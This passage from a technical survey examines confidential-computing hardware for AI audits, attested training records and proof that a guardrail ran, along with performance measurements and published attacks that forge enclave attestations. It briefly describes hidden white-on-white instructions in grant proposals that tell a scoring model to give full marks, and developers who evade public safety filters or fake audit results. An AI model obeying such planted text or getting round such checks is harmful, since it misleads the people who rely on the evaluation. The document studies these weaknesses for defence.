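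This set-up also requires a lot of trust in Amazon, which provides the protected hardware, runs the cloud and signs the attestations. Enclave users normally rely on the manufacturer and the operator not to collude, but here Amazon is both. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several vendors' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But then a flaw in any of the enclaves could leak the weights and the test questions.

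### Attested records of data and training

A test score shows how a model behaved, but customers and regulators may also want to know how the developer made the model. Many developers publish this information in model cards and datasheets, short documents that describe a model's training, data and test results. Readers usually have to trust that these documents are accurate.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to attest to the entries. A small program inside an enclave computes a property, such as the ratio of men to women in a dataset, and the enclave signs the result together with a hash of the file.

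These records can form a chain. One attestation might link a dataset to its ratio of men to women, a second might link the dataset to the model trained on it, and a third might link the model to one of its predictions. A customer who receives the prediction can follow the hashes back to the data. Outside bodies still have to certify facts that a program cannot compute, such as where the data came from.

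Laminator ran on Intel's SGX without a GPU, so its models were small. The largest was an image classifier with 14.7 million parameters, and a film-review classifier with 2 million parameters took 59 hours to train. The hashing and signing added less than 0.4% to the time for training or testing a model, but between 40% and 3,955% to the time for a single prediction, because signing could take far longer than predicting.

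Duddu and colleagues suggested attesting to a software key once and then using it to sign every prediction, which is faster. They list the remaining overhead as 0.17% to 1.17%, but their timings imply 17% to 117%, so they appear to have printed ratios as percentages.

#### What PAL\*M records

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extended Laminator to language models. Three of them had also worked on the earlier system. Their prototype combines a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX with an H100 in confidential mode, and it can attest to ten operations. They fall into three groups:

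- Data: how the developer cleaned and prepared a dataset, and how a feature such as word length varies across it.
- Models: the data and settings used for training or fine-tuning, how the developer compressed the model, and how it scored on a test.
- Use: which model wrote a reply, and the earlier conversation that influenced it.

The enclave hashes the inputs and outputs of each operation. Its attestation contains these hashes, the name of the operation, and evidence that the GPU was genuine and in confidential mode. The verifier doesn't need to see the data or the weights, but someone it trusts must say which hashes belong to an approved dataset or model.

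#### Hashing data that does not fit in memory

If a dataset fits in the enclave's memory, the enclave can load it, hash it once and use it safely. Language models often train on datasets too large for that, so the data stays on a disk the operator controls. If the enclave hashed the whole dataset first and read records later, the operator could change some of them in between.

PAL\*M avoids this by hashing each record as the program reads it. But training software usually reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for every order. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which does not depend on the order:

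*H* = *h*(*b*₁) × *h*(*b*₂) × … × *h*(*b*ₙ) mod *q*

Here *b*₁ to *b*ₙ are the records, *h* turns each record into a number, and *q* is a very large prime. "Mod *q*" means the computer keeps only the remainder after dividing by *q*.

Suppose three records have the values 3, 5 and 7, and *q* is 11. Their product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. Multiplying them in any other order gives the same result. If the operator replaces the record whose value is 5 with one whose value is 4, the product becomes 84 and the remainder becomes 7, so the change is visible. In the real system, *q* has 2,048 binary digits, so finding a false record that leaves the result unchanged is infeasible.

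The operator could still cheat by supplying the right records in the wrong order, which can affect what a model learns. The enclave therefore attaches a position number to each record before hashing it. If the program requests record 3 and the operator supplies record 7, the final hash will be wrong.

This method only works if the program reads every record exactly once. It also produces a different hash from the ordinary one that a regulator may have on file for the dataset. PAL\*M can compute both hashes in one enclave and attest that they describe the same data, and the developer can reuse that attestation whenever it uses the dataset. Producing the attestation took about five and a half minutes for a hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels. At that rate, the whole collection would take more than nine hours.

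#### What the records cost

Chantasantitam and colleagues compared running times inside the same protected machine, both with and without PAL\*M. In the rows that involve a dataset, the data stayed on disk.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 on BookCorpus | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Compressing Llama-3.1-8B | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
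| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Chat of 50 questions with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| Single-question test with Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Measuring one attribute across BookCorpus | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |

The PAL\*M paper reports an overhead below 11% for common operations. It divides the extra time by the total time with PAL\*M, whereas the table divides it by the original time and so gives higher figures. Neither calculation includes the enclave's own overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a noticeable delay for users on the same combination of hardware.

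Hashing a record from disk takes about 2.4 milliseconds whatever the operation, so the relative slowdown depends mainly on how much other work the machine does for each record. The hashing time is small compared with the 311 milliseconds that fine-tuning Llama spends on each record, but large for a simple count, which takes less than 4 milliseconds. A faster kind of multiset hash roughly halved the hashing time for the count, but its timing could leak information about private data.

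For single questions, hashing the model's 15 gigabytes of weights took nearly all the extra time. The 50-question chat needed almost the same amount of hashing, so a service that hashed its model once and then answered many questions would add much less time per reply.

#### How secure the records are

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for any sequence of messages that would let an attacker break a stated security rule. It found none, even when the attacker controlled the host machine, its disk and the network. This is stronger evidence than a list of failed attacks. But Tamarin examined a simplified model of the protocol, so the actual code could still contain mistakes. The analysis also assumes that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works correctly, and excludes physical attacks and side channels, which reveal secrets through signs such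 as timing.

A developer could run a model many times and publish only the best reply. To make this harder, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the verifier publish random numbers that expire after a set time and accept only attestations that contain a current one, though the developer could still make several attempts before the number expired. They also suggest that the verifier ask for attestations of whole chats, so that it can see the earlier replies.

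### Proof that a safety filter ran

Users of someone else's chatbot cannot see whether its safety filter, or guardrail, is on. Jin, Duan and colleagues (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026) built a system that attests that the guardrail is on for AI agents, which are programs in which a model plans steps and uses tools such as web search.

The developer puts an open-source filter, inside an open-source wrapper program, in an enclave. After the chip measures both, the developer loads the private agent, whose instructions may be a trade secret. The agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper, which passes every input, tool call and reply through the filter. When a user asks for proof, the enclave signs the measurement of the wrapper and filter together with a hash of the reply. The user compares the measurement with the published code.

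Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS Nitro Enclaves. They tried two filters: Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web. Running the filters and generating replies took 25% to 38% longer inside an enclave than outside one. Each attestation took another tenth of a second, and a user could check it in 5 milliseconds. The enclave needed a machine that cost about 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the smallest suitable ordinary one.

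They also simulated tampering by changing a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the reply itself in 100. The checks caught every change. This shows that they had connected the hashes and signatures correctly, but it is little evidence of security against a skilled attacker, who would look for a way into the enclave instead.

#### What users can infer

In this experiment, the agent's language model, GPT-5.1, and the model behind Llama Guard both ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent requests for both to outside companies over the internet. A user can therefore verify which service the code was supposed to call and what the code did with the answer, but has to trust that the service ran the right model.

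The researchers also built a demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, in which a user asked an agent whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency. The agent advised against it and offered an attestation. In this version, the signed data included the answer but not the question, so a dishonest developer could present a genuine answer as the reply to a different question. The design allows the enclave to sign both.

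Jin and colleagues write that nobody should interpret or advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety, for three reasons.

In one test, the filter Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. A valid attestation could therefore accompany a harmful reply that the filter missed.

The filter's code is public, so a malicious developer can practise getting past it in private. An agent that gives false financial advice could learn to phrase that advice so that it passes the filter, and every reply would still come with a genuine attestation.

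Finally, the enclave does not measure the private agent. A flaw in the wrapper might let the agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only written instructions, not code. They also want researchers to agree on which filters are good enough, since most users cannot judge that from the code.

### A design for reviewing grant applications

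Attested records could also be useful where an AI system judges people's work. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes them for public agencies that use a language model to help score research proposals. These agencies want to keep the model and scoring guide secret so that applicants cannot tailor proposals to them, but rejected applicants want to know that the agency used the declared model on the proposal as submitted.

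The agency would first record a hash of the submitted file. It would then remove hidden material, such as white-on-white instructions for the model to give full marks, and record a second hash and a list of anything suspicious. An enclave would score the cleaned text and sign a bundle containing both hashes, the measurements of the model and scoring guide, the time and the scores. An appeals board could check the bundle against a list of approved versions the agency had published in advance. Human reviewers would make the final decision.

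Cleaning the file is the weakest step, because it happens outside the enclave and the agency could remove a strong section along with the hidden text. To detect this, an appeals board would have to repeat the cleaning on the original file. Bicakci also warns that an agency has a conflict of interest if it maintains the list of approved versions, and that an attestation cannot show that the scores are fair. The design has no prototype or measurements so far.

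### What the prototypes have not tested

The largest model in any of these audits or records had 8 billion parameters, and all the models inside the enclaves were public. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a later prototype that lets several parties ask private questions about a shared document, also used open models on one H100. Trask and colleagues, however, tested a proprietary model in the pilot with Google DeepMind, also on one H100.

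A trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up about 2,000 gigabytes. It would fill at least 22 GPUs of the size PAL\*M used, and hashing it at PAL\*M's speed would take about an hour. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that GPUs with a confidential mode could not yet work together. Blackwell GPUs have since made this possible by encrypting the links between them, as Asad and Grunseid describe, but none of these prototypes has used this feature for an audit.

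The gap is much wider for training. PAL\*M's training run used one GPU and about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a twenty-millionth of the EU threshold. Chantasantitam and colleagues think each machine in a cluster could attest to its own share of the data, since multiset hashes are easy to combine. They leave open how a verifier should handle machines that fail or send false reports.

None of the prototypes has recorded a long agent task either. The longest exchange was PAL\*M's chat of 50 questions about short stories. An agent that works for a day may read thousands of web pages and write and run programs. A record of the software that the enclave loaded at the start would not cover all of this. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an attested agent can still acquire new tools without anyone noticing. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) outlines how to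 tie a log of an agent's actions to the hardware's attestation, but it is a design note rather than a test.

Finally, nobody in these experiments had a reason to cheat. A real developer might want to hide a bad score or learn the test questions, and could spend months looking for a weakness in a machine it controlled. Jin and colleagues came closest to testing this when they simulated tampering with their own system.

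## Measured speed and cost of protected hardware

In measurements on real hardware, protection on a single server can reduce the speed of running a model by as little as 1% to 3%, and it reduces training speed by roughly 10% to 32%. These losses are far smaller than early estimates for several GPUs suggested. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated that training on four protected GPUs would take 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the worst model. They had no public driver that let protected GPUs train together, so they imitated the encryption with their own code.

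Papers calculate these losses in different ways. Here, a drop from 100 tokens per second to 80 is a 20% loss. Some papers divide the difference by the lower speed, which would give 25%.

### Where the time goes

Calculations inside the GPU barely slow down. Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. Delays occur when data or commands travel between chips.

**Copying data.** In the same tests, data moved from the processor to the GPU at 11 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, down from 55 without it. This makes loading a model slower, but only a few kilobytes cross this link for each token the model generates (Verma and Drean, 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*).

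**Launching work.** The processor directs the GPU by sending a command for each small program it has to run. Asad and Grunseid found that each launch took 15.7 microseconds on a protected B200, compared with 3.45 without protection, because the command travels over an encrypted channel. A 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 launches to write one token for each of eight users:

185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

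The whole step took only 4.5 milliseconds without protection, so the extra launch time reduced the speed by a third. Operators can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a sequence of launches and replaying it with one command. In a simplified test program, recording the full step cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

Software that serves a model normally prepares the next step while the GPU is still sending back the latest tokens. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for that transfer to finish. With a standard version of SGLang, a widely used serving program, the share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57%, and the server lost up to 39% of its speed. NVIDIA's patches move the waiting to a separate thread. With them, the loss on a single GPU was usually about 1% or less, but it was 6.5% for one combination of long prompts and long replies.

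**Exchanging results between GPUs.** A model that is split across GPUs has to combine partial results many times per token. Encrypting the links on Blackwell reduced their bandwidth by 10% to 18%, and the delay for a small message rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. But Verma and Drean measured almost the same extra delay on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt these links, so encryption can't be the main cause. They suspect NVIDIA's closed firmware. The switches between GPUs can normally add up partial results in transit, but Blackwell's confidential mode treats the switches as untrusted and sends them only encrypted data, so the GPUs have to do the additions themselves.

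### Why the loss varies

Many of these delays are fixed for each step, so they matter less when the GPU does more work per step, for example by processing many requests together in a batch. Verma and Drean ran the large model Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, using a serving program without the patches. The server lost 48% of its speed with a single short request and 30% with 32 long ones.

Larger models also give the GPU more work per launch. On one H200, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters lost 8%, while one with 70 billion lost 1%. But total size can be misleading, because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Yin and Wang measured losses of 25% to 28% for two such models, compared with 13% to 14% for models of similar size that use all their parameters.

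The effect of prompt length depends on how the operator divides the model. On a single B300, the loss for a 31-billion-parameter model fell from 22% to 11% when Verma and Drean switched from short prompts and replies to much longer ones. If several GPUs share the work of each layer, they have to exchange results for every token of the prompt. Asad and Grunseid found that the loss in this set-up rose from 9% to 14.5% as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. When they ran another model without sharing its attention layers in this way, the loss fell from 11% to 2% over the same range.

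Longer replies reduce the loss because the server processes the prompt only once. On eight B200s, the loss fell from 14.4% with 256-token replies to 1.1% with 2,048-token replies.

### Results for running a model

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compared enclaves on Intel processors with one on an H100 GPU, using Meta's Llama 2 models. On one Intel processor, the enclaves reduced performance by about 5% to 11%. On two, a TDX virtual machine reduced it by 12% to 24%, partly because the processors encrypt the data they exchange and partly because the software placed data in the wrong processor's memory.

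They also found that a protected H100 GPU could cost up to twice as much per token as a protected CPU when handling few requests at once. With short prompts, the costs were equal at 128 simultaneous requests. With longer prompts, the GPU became competitive at fewer requests. An evaluator usually has all the test questions in advance and can send them in large batches, so a GPU will often be the better choice.

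The table gives the loss of speed in the main studies. Hopper chips such as the H100 are now the earlier generation.

| Study | Hardware | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 Intel processor | Llama 2 7B | 5–11% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference* | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference* | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
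| Yin and Wang | 1 B300, standard software | Four models, 26B to 35B | 13–28% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300s, patched software | Qwen3.5-397B | 1–7.5% |

The two H100 studies used different models, host processors and ways of sending requests, and neither shows which of these differences explains the gap between their results. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, confidential mode also increased the wait for the first token by 22% to 28% and caused the larger model to reach its maximum load sooner.

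Asad and Grunseid's Blackwell benchmark, posted in August 2026, is the most useful for judging what is now possible. They compared protected and unprotected runs on the same server, disks and GPUs. They tested MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters that uses 6 billion per token. For the main eight-GPU result, they ran the test five times in each mode, then repeated the whole comparison. Protection reduced speed by 3.6% in the first comparison and 2.8% in the second. It also used 700 megabytes of each GPU's 183 gigabytes of memory, but did not increase power use.

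Operators who can't patch their software may be able to recover some of the lost speed by changing a setting. Yin and Wang turned off the feature that prepares the next step early, which raised the speed of a protected B300 from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. That was about 1% below an unprotected B300 with the same setting, but 9% below the best unprotected speed, because an unprotected B300 runs faster with the feature on.

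All the Blackwell figures come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing, and many are from single runs. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations of load and prompt length in its own table reach that level, and the average loss is about 4%. Still, some of the worst results come from Verma and Drean, whose company runs all its models in enclaves, and the studies broadly agree that unadapted software causes most of the large losses.

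### How many GPUs one enclave can cover

A GPU enclave can now cover more than one GPU. NVIDIA released Hopper's eight-GPU mode for general use in April 2025, and Blackwell servers can protect groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Some papers say that an enclave can't cover more than one, which was true of many earlier systems, including the H100 server that Gu and colleagues tested.

Asad and Grunseid ran language models on eight protected GPUs, as did Verma and Drean. Yin and Wang ran two enclaves side by side, each with two B300s, and measured 510 gigabytes per second between the GPUs in an enclave, more than 40 times the speed of the protected link to the processor. A software fault stopped them from testing all eight GPUs together.

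These measurements used at most eight GPUs. There appear to be no public measurements of how much confidential mode slows NVIDIA's 72-GPU Rubin rack.

### The cost of a 10-million-token evaluation

Suppose an evaluator needs a model to write 10 million tokens, or about 4,900 replies of 2,048 tokens each. In the first of Asad and Grunseid's two eight-GPU comparisons, the server produced 2,586 tokens per second without protection and 2,493 with it:

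| Set-up | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s, unprotected | 64.4 minutes | 8.6 |
| 8 B200s, protected | 66.9 minutes | 8.9 |
| 4 B200s, protected | 68.9 minutes | 4.6 |

Protection adds about two and a half minutes, or a third of a GPU-hour, which is negligible compared with the staff time and legal work needed to arrange the test. The number of GPUs matters much more. Four protected GPUs finish almost as quickly as eight unprotected ones and use about half the GPU-hours.

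Poorly configured software would slow the evaluation more, but not enough to make it impractical. Halving the speed would add 64 minutes and 8.6 GPU-hours to the test. The CPU-only prototype in Attestable Audits would need about nine weeks to generate 10 million tokens, even with a much smaller model.

These times don't include starting the enclave, checking its attestation or loading the model. Loading can take longer than the delay that protection adds during the test. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model into a protected B300 with a standard loader, but 8.4 seconds with a loader they had designed for confidential mode.

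### Training on one server

Training slows down more than running a model because the GPUs exchange large updates at every step. Two groups have measured the loss on eight protected GPUs:

| Study | Hardware | Training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 43B mixture-of-experts model | 10% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41B model, 16-bit numbers | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41B model, 8-bit numbers | 19% |
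| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 32% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 30% |

LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, requires less calculation per step than full fine-tuning but nearly as much coordination, so protection takes a larger share of the time. Using 8-bit numbers has a similar effect because it speeds up the calculations but not the exchanges between GPUs.

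The two groups used different models and training software, so it isn't clear why Verma and Drean's losses are higher. Even in Verma and Drean's worst result, training takes about one and a half times as long, far less than the 8.7 times that Lee and colleagues estimated. Lee and colleagues had checked their imitation against real hardware on only one GPU, so there were no links between GPUs to protect. They also found that sending fewer but larger updates cut the slowdown for their worst model from 41.6 times to about 3 times, which may still be useful.

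### Training on a cluster

No one appears to have published measurements of protected training across several servers. Results from one server don't show how fast it would run, because data leaving a server takes a much slower route. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between GPUs and the network, so data has to pass from the GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to the second GPU. Asad and Grunseid describe this detour but did not measure the slowdown.

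Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier work that found a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between protected H100 machines in the cloud, compared with 40 without protection. A full set of 16-bit updates for a model with 70 billion parameters is 140 gigabytes, which would take 3.5 seconds to send at the normal speed and about 47 seconds at the protected speed. Real training systems divide up this traffic and send some of it during calculations, so the overall slowdown could be much smaller than these figures suggest, but tests on one server cannot measure it.

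Hardware that supports a standard called TDISP may remove the detour by letting GPUs and network cards exchange encrypted data directly with an enclave, but Asad and Grunseid write that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet available on their system. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a "Confidential Bare Metal" product for companies that build frontier models.

Overhead is therefore no longer a good reason to reject private tests or certified audits that fit on one server. It could still be a serious obstacle to compute verification if every chip had to train in confidential mode. A 10% loss across 100,000 GPUs would equal the computing power of 10,000 GPUs, and the loss on a real cluster could be higher.

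## Security tests of protected hardware

A verifier can rely on protected hardware only if the operator cannot forge its attestations. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups forged attestations on current server processors, in one case with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

### Why governance is a harder case than cloud privacy

A company that rents a protected server mostly fears someone with the operator's access, such as a cloud employee who copies customers' records or a hacker who has taken over the cloud's management software. The cloud company has little reason to take its own servers apart to spy on one customer, and it keeps strangers out of its buildings. Chip makers designed server enclaves for these conditions. Chuang, Seto and colleagues point out in *TEE.fail* that such enclaves rely on the operator for physical security, even though many people use them because they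 don't want to trust it.

In compute verification, the potential attacker is the operator of the hardware. A developer or government that wants to hide a training run may own the building, choose the staff and keep a server on a workbench for months. It already owns the data on the machine, so its aim is to get a valid signature on a false report. A cloud customer can tolerate some doubt about attestation if the data stays secret, but a verifier has no other evidence to rely on.

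In private testing, the risk of a physical attack depends on where the test runs. If it runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator faces the same problem as a compute verifier, because the party being checked has physical access to the machine. If it runs in a cloud that neither side owns, neither has that access.

### Which guarantees failed

Chuang and colleagues, mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, tested recent Intel and AMD server processors in 2025. Earlier work estimated that the necessary equipment would cost about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an article that puts the time required at three minutes, while the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless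 TEEs* puts it at about 15 minutes.

On Intel machines, the researchers recovered the key used to certify a machine's attestations, even though Intel's checks rated the machine fully up to date. With that key, they could use any computer, with no enclave running, to sign a report describing any software they chose. According to the forum post, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

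The AMD result was narrower. The attack recovered a key belonging to a program inside a protected virtual machine, not the key the chip uses to sign attestations. The virtual machine's protection had failed, but this alone would not let an operator forge AMD's attestation reports.

NVIDIA's attestation failed because of the Intel keys. A GPU enclave depends on a protected virtual machine on the processor. Once Chuang and colleagues could fake that virtual machine, they could present a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, without breaking into a GPU. Two applications, including a chat interface for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's check while running without any protection. A developer who could do the same in an audit could swap the model or invent the score and still pass all the verifier's checks.

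The researchers also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose currency had a market value of $57 million. Secret gave every participating enclave a copy of one master key, so breaking into one enclave gave the researchers the key to the whole network. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that server processors lack another guarantee: they can confirm that their memory is encrypted but not that it is current, so a protected machine may continue working with old data that an attacker has chosen. The attack uses a small device that takes minutes to install. Unlike earlier equipment, the device doesn't cause a memory slowdown that could reveal the attack. The attacker must also control the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX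 and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

Some of the other attacks would have worked even on servers in a locked room. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines and forge their attestations. It worked every time and needed no physical access. *Mior* (2026) attacked the same part of the processor and achieved much the same result. *SKYFALL* let highly privileged software recover data from inside AMD's protected machines.

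| Attack | Access | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail on Intel | Physical, plus the operating system | Secrecy and attestation, including the combined check with NVIDIA |
| TEE.fail on AMD | Physical, plus the operating system | Secrecy of a program's signing key |
| DDRop on Intel TDX | Physical, plus control of the server | Freshness of memory, and attestation |
| DDRop on AMD | Physical, plus control of the server | Freshness of memory |
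| Fabricked and Mior on AMD | Software only | Secrecy and integrity of memory, and attestation |
| SKYFALL on AMD | Software only | Secrecy of data |

Attestation can also mislead a user when no key has leaked, because it identifies the software but not the machine running it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a user's connection to an enclave. With all seven, a user could verify a legitimate server and still encrypt data to a malicious one. The problem affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other systems. An evaluator who sends secret questions to an enclave therefore needs to know which machine receives them and what software it is running.

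### What the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD didn't dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. In a separate note, Intel (2025) says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against changed or replayed data. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no fix because physical attacks are also outside the scope of its protection.

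Existing chips may not be fixable, because Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the memory encryption of current processors. Intel's earlier encryption, used on chips for personal computers, was stronger but covered at most 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some of that strength to cover a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues say that providing the stronger encryption at that scale will take more research, so a data centre built today would probably keep the weakness for as long as it used these processors.

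NVIDIA likewise excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the GPU from its threat model, but TEE.fail bypassed NVIDIA's attestation by attacking another company's processor, without such an attack on the GPU.

AMD sometimes releases protections against attacks it considers out of scope. It declined to fix an earlier physical attack, described in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, but in December 2025 it released extra protections against another, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. It also fixed a flaw that a malicious host could exploit through software, according to its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. But AMD treats some software attacks as out of scope too, and in *SNPeek* it classes a set of side channels available to a malicious host as known behaviour.

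Schneier, a security researcher, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves are meant to address. The chip makers' position is reasonable when the customer trusts the cloud company's guards and fears only its software. Schneier's objection is much stronger in governance, where the guards work for the party under inspection. Intel itself advises anyone relying on an attestation to find out how the machine is physically protected. A verifier can therefore trust an attestation only as far as it trusts the building's security.

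### What NVIDIA's closed design hides

Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, first released their independent review of NVIDIA's GPU protection in 2025. They found six routes that data takes between the protected virtual machine and an H100, and checked each for leaks.

NVIDIA encrypts most of the commands and data on these routes, but a hostile host can still see when the driver sends commands to the GPU's control processor, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. How long a transfer takes can reveal its approximate size. The signals that confirm the GPU has erased its memory are also unprotected, so a host could tamper with them. Gu and colleagues call the overall effect a partial loss of integrity. They did not extract any weights or user data, and they reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

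Gu and colleagues could not assess the route that matters most for an audit, which runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on its GPUs. This route carries the model's weights, the input data and the programs that process them. CUDA's main components are closed, so they marked both the secrecy and the integrity of the route as unknown and could offer only "reasoned speculation" about its protection. They had the same difficulty inside the chip. NVIDIA said in a talk that one of the GPU's security processors produces the attestation, but in its patents it assigned the job to a different one, and outsiders can't see which is right.

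Their results also apply only to a single H100. Eight-GPU Blackwell enclaves have more links and firmware and would need a separate review.

### Whether the factory made the chip as designed

Even a perfect design offers no protection if someone alters the chip before delivery, and software updates cannot remove such changes. Chip makers test whether a chip does what its designers intended, but rarely whether it does anything else. Cankaya and colleagues list several ways an adversary could exploit this. A circuit block bought from another company could contain a hidden function. Someone at the factory could alter the chemical make-up of a few transistors, or substitute a different piece of silicon inside the finished package.

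Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) propose in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that several checks be combined, since none is enough alone, and that the strictest be reserved for chips where an attack would do the most harm. They also suggest neutral verification bodies and ways for manufacturers to share evidence without exposing trade secrets. Chips that enforce an agreement between rival states would presumably need the strictest checks, but the states would first have to agree on which verification bodies are neutral.

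An honestly made chip can still have mistakes in its root of trust, and some of them can never be patched. *Mjolnir* (2026), which uses AI agents to find such mistakes, studied 34 known security-relevant bugs in the core firmware of Caliptra, an open-source root of trust. Fifteen involved failures such as missing permission checks or faulty signature verification. Outsiders can search Caliptra's code but not that of closed designs, so the count doesn't show that Caliptra is worse.

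### How a verifier could respond

One way to prevent the developer or the evaluator from tampering with the server is to keep it in a building run by a host that both accept. After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began checking that their enclaves were in secure clouds, or accepting only particular processors in known locations. Intel says that owners can support such checks by identifying the certificates of the machines they control.

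This suits private tests and certified audits, which may need only one server. It would also remove the need to trust Google, which the 2026 pilot relied on even though the model under test came from Google's own AI company. It could also suit a small neutral cluster for rerunning samples of training. But a developer is unlikely to move 100,000 chips into someone else's building, so for the main data centre the verifier has to monitor the operator's own site.

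Watching the site is demanding because an attacker needs little time. An inspector who visits once a month would probably miss a device that someone installed and removed in an afternoon. Cameras would have to cover each server continuously from delivery onwards, including during repairs. The risk also grows with the number of servers. If each server in a cluster of 12,500, with eight GPUs per server, had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of having its key stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9999¹²⁵⁰⁰, or about 71%. An attacker could use one stolen key to sign any number of false reports, though a verifier with a list of all the machines might notice if the reports for one machine showed more work than it could have done.

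Once someone discovers that a key was stolen, the chip maker can limit the damage by revoking it, so that verifiers stop accepting its signatures. But the Intel machine in TEE.fail looked fully up to date, so a verifier would need some other sign that anything was wrong. Revocation also casts doubt on earlier reports signed with that key, unless a transparency log shows that they existed before the theft. Issuing a new key to the same machine achieves little if its owner can extract that one too.

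Hardware and software fixes are only partial so far. Intel offers a memory mode that adds integrity checks on some recent processors. It recommends this mode against one family of physical attacks, but that family does not include TEE.fail. The TEE.fail researchers suggested software countermeasures, but The Hacker News reported that these would probably be expensive.

#### Several vendors, or one sealed box

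Running the same audit on hardware from several vendors makes a false result harder to produce, because an attacker has to forge all the attestations. But each machine receives the weights and the test questions, so a leak from any one exposes them. If each of *n* machines has an independent chance *p* of failing, then

chance of a forged result = *p*ⁿ

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

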